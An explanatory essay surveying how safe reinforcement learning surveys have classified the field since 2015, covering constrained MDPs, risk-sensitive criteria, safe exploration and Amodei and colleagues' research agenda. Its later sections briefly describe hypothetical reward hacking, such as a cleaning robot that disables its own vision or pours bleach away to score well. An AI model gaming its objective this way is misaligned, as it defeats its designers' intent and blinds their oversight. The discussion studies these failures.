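# How surveys of safe reinforcement learning have organized the field since 2015

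## What a safe reinforcement learning survey has to sort

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behavior to score higher. Programs trained this way have beaten strong human players at Go and at video games, and engineers have applied the method to robots, driving, medical treatment and the fine-tuning of language models. A bad move in a game can only lose the game, but a car or a drug-dosing system can injure someone the first time it makes a mistake. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with such cases.

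Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put the growth of the safe reinforcement learning literature at tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years. Surveys since 2015 have disagreed on how to divide this literature, partly because "safe" has several precise meanings, and a method can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

### Agents, policies and exploration

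At every step the agent is in some state (for a robot, its position, its speed and whatever its gripper holds) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Researchers usually discount it by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Many policies give each action a probability instead of picking one. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

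An agent that starts with no knowledge has to explore, which means taking some actions just to learn what they do. One common method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε, without accounting for danger. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, and that in a high-risk environment it cannot avoid all such visits without knowledge from outside its own experience.

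A model of the environment, which is one form of such knowledge, describes which states may follow which actions, and how probably. In model-based methods, the designers supply a model or the agent estimates one from data, and the agent can use it to predict an outcome before acting. Model-free methods improve the policy from experience alone. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) covers work that uses functions from control theory to prove that a system stays stable or inside a safe set. Kushwaha and Biron find it intuitive that a model should allow stronger safety guarantees, yet they see a decisive shift towards model-free formulations in this work since 2017.

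### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of all this is the Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$; "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The reward function is $r(s,a)$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A policy $\pi$ then has the expected return

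$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

Safety has no term of its own here. Designers can write harm into the reward as a negative number, but then enough reward elsewhere makes up for it. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which the usual reference is Eitan Altman's work of 1999, keeps the two apart. It adds a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, which records unsafe events, and a budget $d$:

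$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a set limit. Designers can add further costs, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prevalent formalism of recent years. Most methods for solving it turn the limit into a penalty on cost that rises whenever the agent exceeds the limit.

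The constraint limits the total cost of a run only on average, so a single run can exceed the limit. It also usually discounts later costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start. If costs cannot be negative, setting $d$ to zero forbids all cost, but Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a tight bound can ruin the agent's performance on the task.

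### One robot, several kinds of safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, illustrates its problems with a robot that cleans an office. Suppose such a robot carries used glasses to the kitchen. On the short route, through a busy corridor, it earns 10 points and breaks an average of 0.2 glasses per run. On the long route, it earns 6 points and breaks none. Each broken glass has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1 per run, and there is no discounting.

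The best policy in this CMDP randomly chooses the short route in half of the runs. It earns 8 points on average and breaks an average of 0.1 glasses per run, exactly what the budget allows. A fixed penalty does not produce this behavior. If designers deduct 10 points per glass, the short route always scores higher on average, 8 to 6, and if they deduct 30, the long route always does, 6 to 4. The mixed policy is safe by the CMDP's definition, even though the robot will keep breaking glasses indefinitely.

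Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may let go of only when the glass is on a stable surface. This is a state-wise constraint, a limit $c(s_t,a_t) \le w$ that must hold at every step rather than on average. With $w = 0$, the robot can take only the long route and earns 6 points. A chance constraint, which requires a limit to hold with at least a stated probability, lies between a state-wise constraint and a limit on the average. It can also distinguish between patterns of breakage that have the same average. Breaking one glass in every tenth run and dropping a tray of ten in every hundredth both average 0.1 broken glasses per run, but requiring no breakage in at least 95 percent of runs rules out the first pattern and allows the second.

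A survey also has to distinguish when the rule applies. The robot may settle on the long route only after a month of trying the short one. Zhao and colleagues write the policies that the agent passes through while learning as $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. Safety during training requires every one of these policies to respect the constraints, whereas safety after convergence requires it only of $\pi_n$. The weaker requirement may be enough for a robot that learns in a simulator, but one that learns in a real office will have broken glasses before it settles on the long route.

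Definitions of the field differ on when constraints must hold. García and Fernández speak of respecting them during learning "and/or" deployment, while Kushwaha and colleagues require it during both. Read literally, the second definition would exclude every method that violates constraints while learning a safe policy, including the penalty-adjusting methods that Kushwaha and colleagues themselves review, which raise the penalty in response to violations.

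The estimate of 0.2 broken glasses per run leaves the designers with two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. Someone may step out of a doorway and cause a glass to fall, an accident of the kind the estimate already allows for. The second is that the estimate itself may be wrong. If it comes from a week when the office was half empty and the true rate is 0.4, the coin-tossing policy breaks 0.2 glasses per run, double the budget, even though nobody miscalculated. García and Fernández call the first kind inherent uncertainty and the second parameter uncertainty. Brunke and colleagues distinguish similarly between random noise and the unknown part of a robot's dynamics, such as how the weight is distributed in a load it has never carried. Experience can reduce the error in the model but can't prevent chance accidents, and a policy that allows for those accidents may still rest on a bad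 estimate.

All of this takes the cost function as given. If the robot's cost function counts only glasses, the robot can knock over a vase to save time and still stay within its budget. Amodei and colleagues trace such accidents to an objective that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and they also describe a robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and disables its own vision. Researchers call this a specification problem, because the stated reward or constraint does not express what the designers want. Limiting the cost at every step instead of on average does not help, because the limit is on the wrong quantity. The problem is different when a robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies. Its objective may be correct, and the harm comes from how it learns.

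Gu and colleagues list five definitions of safety. Two are general definitions from a dictionary and an encyclopedia, and three come from the research literature. Under the first of these three, an agent is safe if it never reaches a state that people have labeled unsafe. Under the second, it is safe if it acts and generalizes in accordance with human desires. Under the third, it is safe if it can return from any state it visits, so that its errors are reversible. If nobody has labeled a broken vase as unsafe, a robot that breaks one meets the first of these three definitions but not the other two. Gu and colleagues do not choose among the five definitions, and their review covers methods that fit any of them.

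### What authors decide when they classify

There are too many papers on safe reinforcement learning to compare one by one, so surveys group them by some principle. That principle first determines what belongs to the field. Kushwaha and colleagues treat reward specification as complementary to safe reinforcement learning, which places outside the field the case of a robot that breaks a vase because its reward doesn't account for it. Amodei and colleagues treat that case as central, and safe exploration is one of their five problems. Kushwaha and Biron (a different Kushwaha) survey the use of certain control-theoretic functions, and they left out papers that used only generic constrained learning.

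The grouping also determines which methods a reader sees side by side. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier surveys were organized by solution method, with too little attention to how researchers had formulated the problem. In the glass-carrying robot example, one algorithm finds the coin-tossing policy and scores 8, while another finds the long route and scores 6. A table that lists both under "safe" makes the first look better, even though the two algorithms solved different problems.

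A survey's headings also affect which gaps in the research readers notice. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Liu and colleagues, divides constraints into cumulative ones, which limit cost over a whole run, and instantaneous ones, which apply at each step. Readers can then count the methods under each heading, and Gu and colleagues report that most CMDP methods work on cumulative cost and only a few on immediate cost. A shortage is much harder to notice when no heading exists for it. The standard CMDP, for instance, has one fixed transition function $P$, so it doesn't cover an office whose layout changes halfway through a run. Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods For Nonstationary Environments* (2026) bases a classification on such changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey in Chinese by Wang, Wang and Cheng,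 gives offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data without fresh trial and error, its own class alongside two others, changes to the learning process and changes to the learning objective.

Survey authors also rate one another's work, and the ratings depend on the topics the raters choose. Kushwaha and Biron rate seven earlier surveys and their own by how fully each covers a list of topics, three of which are uses of the control-theoretic functions they review. García and Fernández's survey gets the lowest rating on all three. Under Kushwaha and Biron's key, that rating can mean just that a survey is older than the literature on the topic.

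Any classification of this field therefore raises three questions: what it sorts by, which differences between methods it makes visible, and what it has no place for. The third is the hardest to answer from the survey alone, because surveys seldom list what their headings miss. A reader usually has to take a case from elsewhere, such as the vase, and check whether it fits under any heading. The table shows what each of the works named so far sorts by.

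| Year | Work | What it sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | García and Fernández | Which part of learning a method changes: the optimization criterion or the exploration |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Where in the design and training of a system the fault arises |
| 2021 | *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* | Whether a constraint is cumulative or instantaneous |
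| 2021–22 | Brunke and colleagues | What a method uses learning for, and how strong its safety guarantee is |
| 2022 | Gu and colleagues | Five practical questions; within methods, model-based or model-free |
| 2023 | Zhao and colleagues | Whether state-wise safety holds during training or only after convergence |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Changed learning process, changed objective, or offline learning |
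| 2024 | Wachi and colleagues | The mathematical form of the constraint |
| 2025–26 | Kushwaha and colleagues | One agent or several, within the CMDP |
| 2025–26 | Kushwaha and Biron | The type of control-theoretic function and its role in the algorithm |
| 2026 | Tomashevskiy | How the safety mechanism adapts to a changing environment |

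## The 2015 split between changing the objective and changing exploration

García and Fernández wrote their 2015 survey to give safe reinforcement learning an established taxonomy, which they said it lacked. The papers they covered used "risk" to mean different things: the variance of the return, its worst possible value, the chance of a crash, or a state the agent had never seen before. Some of the methods began outside safety research. Researchers had used examples from a teacher to reduce an agent's random exploration, and the technique turned out to reduce helicopter crashes as well.

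The 2015 survey's definition of safe reinforcement learning is broad enough to cover all of this. It includes any method that learns to maximize expected return where designers also need acceptable performance "and/or" obedience to safety constraints, so an investment program that only aims for steadier profits qualifies without any safety constraint. These requirements can apply during learning "and/or" deployment, so the definition covers both an algorithm that crashes a helicopter while learning but later flies it well and one that never crashes it.

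García and Fernández classify methods by the part of ordinary reinforcement learning each one changes. Some methods change the optimization criterion, which is the quantity the learner maximizes together with any constraints on it. Others keep the criterion and change how the agent explores. Each class is divided into four branches here, though the original taxonomy groups three of the exploration branches under the heading of external knowledge.

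| Class | Branch | What the designers change |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization criterion | Worst case | The learner maximizes the return of the worst run, or the return under the worst plausible model |
| Optimization criterion | Risk-sensitive | The learner trades return against a measure of risk |
| Optimization criterion | Constrained | The learner maximizes return among policies that satisfy constraints |
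| Optimization criterion | Other | The learner uses a measure from finance, such as value-at-risk |
| Exploration | Initial knowledge | The agent starts from examples instead of from nothing |
| Exploration | Demonstrations | The agent derives its policy from recordings of a teacher |
| Exploration | Teacher advice | A teacher suggests or takes over actions while the agent learns |
| Exploration | Risk-directed | The agent chooses actions that look risky less often |

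### Changing the criterion

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected return, $\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$, where $R$ is the return of a single run. Two policies with the same average are equally good under this criterion, even if one of them occasionally ends in disaster. The worst-case criterion looks at the minimum instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w\in\Omega^{\pi}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,w}[R],$$

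where $\Omega^{\pi}$ is the set of runs that can occur under policy $\pi$.

García and Fernández illustrate the difference with a three-state problem that Heger published in 1994. Policy $\pi$ has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ and policy $\mu$ has $310+2\gamma$, so $\pi$ is better under the ordinary criterion. But the worst run under $\pi$ returns only $44+2\gamma$, while every run under $\mu$ returns $310+2\gamma$. Choosing $\mu$, the better policy under the worst-case criterion, lowers the average return by one point and raises the worst return by 266.

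Heger also devised a learning rule for this criterion. It modifies Q-learning, a standard model-free method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just observed. Heger's $\hat{Q}$-learning keeps the lowest value so far:

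$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow\min\Big(\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t),\;r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a}\hat{Q}(s_{t+1},a)\Big).$$

The estimate can fall but never rise, so one bad outcome, however improbable, counts against an action permanently. Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 in a simulated cliff world with random outcomes and found its pessimism more harmful than useful. Gaskett's own variant mixes the values of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, it was about as pessimistic as $\hat{Q}$-learning, although the agent at least reached the goal in some cases. Heger's remedy was to ignore returns so low that they occur with less than a chosen probability.

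Designers who distrust their model can take the minimum over models rather than over runs:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R],$$

where $P$ is the set of transition models they consider possible. Take the robot that carries glasses to the kitchen, and suppose its designers deduct 10 points per broken glass. If they think the busy corridor could cost anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 glasses per run, the short route is worth 5 points under the worst model and the long route 6, so the robot goes the long way round. It still averages over ordinary accidents within that model. Under the first form of the criterion, a single run with one broken glass would have been enough to bring the short route down to 0.

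Risk-sensitive criteria let designers choose how much average return they will give up for safety. The form that researchers have studied most passes the return through an exponential function:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]\;=\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)+O(\beta^{2})\Big).$$

With $\beta$ below 0, variance lowers the score and the learner avoids risk. With $\beta$ above 0 it seeks risk, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 the criterion becomes the ordinary one. (García and Fernández state the signs the other way round in their general definition of the parameter, which doesn't fit this formula.)

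Suppose the robot breaks one glass in a fifth of its runs through the corridor and none in the rest, and again loses 10 points per glass. The short route then returns either 10 or 0, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 16, and the long route always returns 6. At $\beta=-0.1$, the short route's value under the criterion is about 7.0, so the robot takes it. At $\beta=-0.2$, that value drops to about 5.9, so the robot takes the long route.

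Another risk-sensitive form subtracts the risk directly from the expected return, as $\max_{\pi}(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\omega)$, where $\omega$ measures risk and a positive $\beta$ now means caution. If $\omega$ is the variance, the robot changes routes once $\beta$ exceeds 0.125. Mihatsch and Neuneier use the temporal-difference error for $\omega$. This error is the gap between what the agent expected from a step and what it got, and they give it more weight when the result is worse than expected.

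García and Fernández argue that variance is a doubtful measure of danger because it penalizes good surprises as much as bad ones and can understate rare, severe losses. Their best evidence is a grid world from Geibel and Wysotzki, in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an error state ends the run. About a fifth of the time, the agent moves in a direction it did not choose. A policy that heads straight for the error states has no more variance than one that heads straight for a goal, because it fails so reliably. The worst case doesn't distinguish the policies either, since it is the same for all of them. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore set $\omega$ to $\rho^{\pi}(s)$, the probability that a run from state $s$ ends in an error state. This measures danger directly, but the agent has to enter error states repeatedly to learn the probability.

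### Constraints, and being able to get back

The constrained criterion keeps the expected return as the thing to maximize and limits the policies that may compete:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_i\le\alpha_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The CMDP is the best-known case, with expected total cost as $h_i$, but several of García and Fernández's examples constrain the return itself rather than a separate cost. One requires $\mathbb{E}[R]\ge\alpha$, which suits designers who already have a decent policy and don't want exploration to make it much worse. Another requires this only with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and a third requires $\mathrm{Var}(R)\le\alpha$. If the robot is rewarded only for deliveries, it can satisfy all three and still break glass along the way. Constraints can also cover things other than physical danger. For example, a system for collecting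 tax debts at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance had to respect legal, business and resource limits.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a constraint of a different sort, on whether the agent can undo what it has done. An MDP is ergodic if the agent can eventually reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Many exploration algorithms owe their guarantees to this assumption. Most physical systems violate it, because they break before they have explored much, and a crashed helicopter cannot take off again. The remedy is to consider only policies that preserve the way back. In the survey's simplified account, this is

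$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr(\text{the agent can return to its initial state})\ge\alpha,$$

where the user chooses the safety level $\alpha$. A robot at the top of a ramp too steep for it to climb would stay there, even if the ramp itself is harmless.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that working with the full set of safe policies is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Their algorithm instead searches a subset of these policies. Any policy it finds is safe by their definition, but it may miss a better one outside the subset. Within the subset, the algorithm favors exploration. In the version that García and Fernández describe, a move earns the agent a bonus proportional to the number of unknown neighboring states it would uncover. In experiments, including simulated exploration of Martian terrain, the method explored better than classical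 methods.

How much protection this constraint gives depends on what the designers include in the state. If the office robot's state includes the glass in its gripper, the robot can't return to its starting state after breaking the glass. If the state includes only position and speed, the robot can drop the glass, return to its starting point and still satisfy the constraint. Later work required the agent to avoid unsafe actions as well as those that would leave it stuck. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the agent has to do this without knowing beforehand which actions are safe in which states.

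The remaining criteria come mostly from finance. Value-at-risk, for instance, is the loss that an investor exceeds only with a given small probability. The Sharpe ratio divides expected return by its standard deviation:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}.$$

Castro and colleagues compared the Sharpe ratio with a variance limit and the ordinary criterion on a portfolio that could include an asset with some risk of default. The ordinary criterion produced a riskier policy with a higher gain than the variance limit did. The Sharpe ratio produced a policy so cautious that it almost never bought the asset, and its proponents suggested considering other measures. Morimura and colleagues estimated the whole distribution of returns, from which a designer can compute many measures of risk, but they had demonstrated their method only on a problem with 14 states.

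### Keeping the criterion and changing exploration

An agent that explores at random can recognize a bad state only after visiting it, so most methods in the exploration half of the taxonomy give the agent outside knowledge. The three branches that use outside knowledge differ in when they provide it.

An agent can receive a teacher's knowledge before it starts learning. Martín and Lope, who won the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, evolved neural networks through breeding and mutation. They put copies of teachers' policies into the initial population and allowed only slight mutations, so the search stayed close to policies that already worked. This initial knowledge helps only until the agent explores beyond the examples and reaches states they don't cover.

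Demonstrations can also replace trial and error almost entirely. Abbeel and colleagues recorded a teacher flying a helicopter, estimated a model of its dynamics from the recordings, used the model to compute a good policy, and then tested it on the real helicopter. García and Fernández call the computation safe because it happens offline. The teacher's skill and the range of situations in the recordings still limit the result.

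Teacher advice continues throughout learning. In Clouse's "ask for help" method, the learner asks when its estimates for all the available actions are close together, which is taken as a sign that it doesn't know what to do. This fails in a maze, where most actions are about equally good. Geramifard and colleagues check each proposed action with a function that predicts catastrophe, and the teacher acts instead whenever the check fails. The 2015 survey treats this as another way of asking for help, though later surveys would call it a safety filter. In other methods, the teacher takes the initiative. Vidal and colleagues gave a person a wireless joystick with a button that punishes the robot and hands over control, so that the person can move it somewhere better before learning resumes. Rosenstein and Barto combine the learner's and teacher's actions as $a=k\,a_E+(1-k)\,a_T$, where $a_E$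 is the learner's exploratory action, $a_T$ is the teacher's and $k$ sets the learner's autonomy.

Risk-directed exploration uses no teacher. Gehring and Precup keep a "controllability" score for each state and action, which they update after each step by

$$C(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow C(s_t,a_t)-\alpha'\big(|\delta_t|+C(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error and $\alpha'$ sets the size of the update. Large surprises push the score down. The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+w\,C(s,a)$, so it drifts towards parts of the environment where it can predict what will happen. The weakness is the same as with Geibel and Wysotzki's error probability: the score means little until the agent has had enough experience, some of it bad, to estimate it.

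García and Fernández place their own method, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), under teacher advice. They introduced it in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012). It needs a safe but mediocre baseline controller, and it treats unfamiliar states as risky. The agent stores cases, each with a state, an action and an estimate of the return from there. The current state counts as known and has risk 0 if it is within a distance $\theta$ of the nearest stored state, and it has risk 1 otherwise.

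In PI-SRL, the agent first learns to imitate the baseline, starting with an empty memory. In a known state, the agent repeats the stored action. In an unknown one, the baseline acts and the agent stores what it did. When the memory is full, the agent drops the cases it has used least. By contrast, a policy that copied the nearest of 600,000 cases, stored during 100 helicopter flights by the baseline, kept crashing because small errors added up and carried the helicopter into situations that no case covered. In a car-parking task with room for 207 cases, the PI-SRL agent was driving almost entirely from stored cases after 40 to 50 trials, and the car hit nothing in either of the two learning runs that García and Fernández plot.

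Then the agent tries to improve on the baseline. In known states it adds a little random noise to the stored action, and in unknown states it hands control back to the baseline until it reaches a known state again. It learns only from runs that score within 5 percent of the best so far, and replaces a stored action only if the noisy one did better than expected. The standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, is the risk parameter. García and Fernández start it at $9\times10^{-7}$ and raise it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too great.

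The method assumes that all error states lie in unknown territory and that the baseline can lead the agent out of it. García and Fernández accept that some accidents will happen once the noise begins, and say the method is completely safe only if training stops after the imitation step. In the survey, they add that a risk function that jumps from 0 to 1 may bring in the teacher too late. A later version gradually raises the probability of following the teacher as the agent approaches unknown territory.

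### Thirty methods, mostly model-free

The survey also lists thirty methods in a table that classifies them by kind of learning algorithm, size of the state and action spaces, form of risk and exploration strategy. Ten of the methods change the criterion and twenty change exploration. Twenty-one are model-free and only six are model-based, although García and Fernández think models are one of the keys to progress. Building a model can itself be dangerous, because the agent may have to explore aggressively to get the data.

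The two classes had also been tried on different problems. Only one of the ten methods that change the criterion had been applied where both states and actions are continuous or numerous, as they are for most robots, compared with eight of the twenty that change exploration. So by 2015 the class with the clearer mathematics had mostly dealt with small problems, and much of the work on helicopters and similar systems depended on teachers. Definitions of risk vary so much that García and Fernández doubt whether one benchmark could test them all. Methods that define risk differently produce different safe policies, and readers cannot tell from the numbers which is safer.

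García and Fernández then cross-classify the methods by whether they optimize risk or only detect it, and by how far ahead the danger lies. Immediate risk is a danger in the present situation, which a teacher or a distance check can detect from the start of training. Long-term risk is a danger some steps ahead, which the agent can usually recognize only after it has learned to estimate it.

| Treatment of risk | Criterion | Position in 2015 |
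|---|---|---|
| Optimize long-term risk | Changed | Most criterion methods |
| Detect immediate risk | Unchanged | Teacher advice |
| Optimize long-term risk and detect immediate risk | Changed | Open |
| Detect long-term risk | Unchanged | Risk-directed exploration |
| Detect immediate and long-term risk | Unchanged | Open |

Both open rows require combining the two approaches. An agent could learn with Geibel and Wysotzki's criterion and ask a teacher for help in unfamiliar states. The teacher would guide it early on, while its estimate of long-term risk is still poor. The two-class tree has no branch for such an agent, since it would change both the criterion and the exploration.

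### Where the boundary gives way

García and Fernández acknowledge that the exploration class includes the criterion class, because an agent that maximizes something different will also explore differently. They also grant that constrained methods could go in either class, since the learner still maximizes expected return, but they put these methods under the criterion because adding a constraint seems to them enough of a change. Risk-directed exploration, they add, would move to the criterion class if someone wrote its risk score as a constraint.

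The first concession matters little if the split depends only on whether a method changes the criterion. Methods that do go in the first class, and all others go in the second. The decision to treat constraints as part of the criterion matters more, because it determines which class the CMDP belongs to, and the CMDP later became the field's prevalent formalism. The reason given for that decision is a convention. A reader who took "criterion" to mean only the quantity being maximized could move all the constrained methods to the second class without contradicting anything the methods do.

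García and Fernández have a good reply about risk-directed exploration. Turning the score into a constraint would give a different algorithm with different results, because a constrained method must satisfy its limit (or satisfy it with a fixed probability), while a risk-directed one only favors safer actions. But the two differ in the strength of their guarantees, and the split doesn't sort methods that way. The exploration class includes both initial knowledge that only makes safe behavior more likely and a check on every action.

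The split also partly tracks when safety has to hold. García and Fernández observe that most methods that change the criterion are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little concern for what happens during learning, whereas most exploration methods are designed to avoid damage while learning. They add that if only the final policy matters, the exploration strategy is not very relevant to safety. This probably explains much of the split's appeal, since changing the objective and changing exploration sound like ways to make an agent safe after learning and safe throughout, respectively.

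The two classes don't reliably indicate whether a method is safe during learning. Moldovan and Abbeel's "Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" changes the objective to keep the agent safe while it explores. Risk-directed methods change exploration but still get into trouble early on. An office manager who wants no broken glasses from the first day therefore has to look at the individual branches within each class.

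The taxonomy has no branch for specification problems. If nobody has told a robot that vases matter, the criterion methods optimize the wrong objective, and most of the exploration methods protect the agent only from dangers that somebody has already defined. Human teachers are a partial exception. In four of the thirty methods, a person decides what counts as risky and could stop a robot that is about to knock over a vase. García and Fernández see this dependence on people as a defect, because the same teacher may step in once and do nothing in a nearly identical situation, or may change their mind partway through about what is dangerous. They therefore want risk detection to be automatic. They have a point about consistency, but automatic detection would also remove the only part of the taxonomy where a person might notice a danger that nobody had specified.

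### Other starting points and later uses

Pecka and Svoboda (2014) reviewed much of the same literature from a robotics perspective in *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper presented while the longer survey was still in revision. They consider a robot that must explore unknown states to collect its training data. Before comparing techniques, they discuss what safety could mean for such a robot, and they say absolute safety is unachievable in a continuous and random world. The techniques range from simple algorithms to ones that use previous experience or predict the next state.

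In an overview organized by definitions of safety, ergodicity is one of the main entries, because Moldovan and Abbeel offer it as a general formulation of safety. In the 2015 tree, it is one of several kinds of constraint, alongside a cap on variance. But the 2015 split identifies which part of a learning algorithm an engineer would alter, which a definition of safety doesn't do. That was likely more useful to the researchers new to the field for whom García and Fernández wrote.

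Later authors still use the 2015 survey as a reference point, but they keep less closely to its boundary. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, begin from the survey and note that new algorithms have appeared since. But they define their subject as avoiding, as far as possible, any trial that causes an irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life. Their definition therefore centers on harm during the search, which the 2015 definition had made optional. Brunke and colleagues describe the split in one sentence, as a previous taxonomy for work up to 2015. They discuss policies that preserve ergodicity under safe exploration, whereas García and Fernández had placed them under changing the objective. Wachi and colleagues, who sort by the form of the constraint, list the requirement that the agent be able to return from states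 it visits among the "other" formulations.

The Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues comes closest to keeping the original division, adding offline learning as a third class. This addition addresses an awkward case in the 2015 taxonomy, which classifies deriving policies from demonstrations under exploration even though, as García and Fernández themselves note, those techniques do not require exploration.

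## Safe exploration as one of several AI safety problems, 2016 to 2018

García and Fernández had treated safe reinforcement learning as a field of its own and divided it into categories. A year later, Amodei and colleagues placed most of the same work under safe exploration, one of five problems in their research agenda. The agenda covers machine learning accidents in general. They define an accident as a case where designers had a task in mind but the system they built for it did something harmful and unexpected, and they sort accidents by where in the system's design and training the fault arose.

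### Where the fault arises

Two of the problems can arise when the objective itself is wrong. One is negative side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase that its objective doesn't mention. The other is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, if designers reward the robot for using bleach because clean offices usually use a lot of it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

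In a second group of accidents, the designers can tell a good result from a bad one, but checking often is impractical. A cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but the robot can ask only occasionally, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight.

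In the third group of problems, the objective is right, and the harm comes from poor data or from a model too simple to represent the agent's surroundings. Safe exploration belongs here because an agent that is still collecting data can put a wet mop in a socket. Distributional shift, where the agent learns in one setting and acts in another, also belongs here. For example, a robot that has never seen an animal may try to wash the office pets with soap. More training helps with this group but can make problems in the first group worse, because the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong objective.

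Designers can penalize the robot for breaking a vase, but they may not think of everything else it could damage in an office. Amodei and colleagues therefore look for a general penalty on side effects, though most of the options they consider have problems. Penalizing any difference from the starting state would also make the robot resist changes that other people make. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box. Penalizing the robot's influence over its surroundings could lead it to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

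### Six approaches to safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. They refer readers to two earlier surveys, including García and Fernández's, for a thorough review, and discuss only general approaches that might matter more as systems grow.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) begins its discussion of safe exploration with a method engineers already used, programming the agent to avoid known catastrophes. A learning helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for designers to anticipate them all. But a little prior knowledge can prevent a lot of harm, just as a person needs to know very little about tigers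 to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

The table lists the six approaches, with the nearest place for each in the 2015 taxonomy.

| Approach | How it works | Nearest place in the 2015 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive criteria | The learner maximizes something other than average return, such as the worst case | Changed criterion |
| Demonstrations | The agent starts from expert behavior and strays from it only a little | Changed exploration |
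| Simulated exploration | The agent makes its mistakes in a simulator and explores cautiously outside it | No branch of its own |
| Bounded exploration | The agent explores freely where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm | Partly changed criterion, through constraints on being able to return |
| Trusted policy oversight | The agent tries only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, according to a model | Closest to teacher advice |
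| Human oversight | The agent checks risky actions with a person first | Teacher advice |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) places both halves of the 2015 taxonomy, changes to the optimality criterion and changes to the exploration process, under safe exploration. It classifies problems by what goes wrong, and both kinds of method address the danger of an agent acting before it knows enough.

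The categories also depend on one another. For example, having people oversee exploration raises the problem of scalable oversight, because an agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for people to judge each one. The agent then has to decide which actions are risky enough to ask about.

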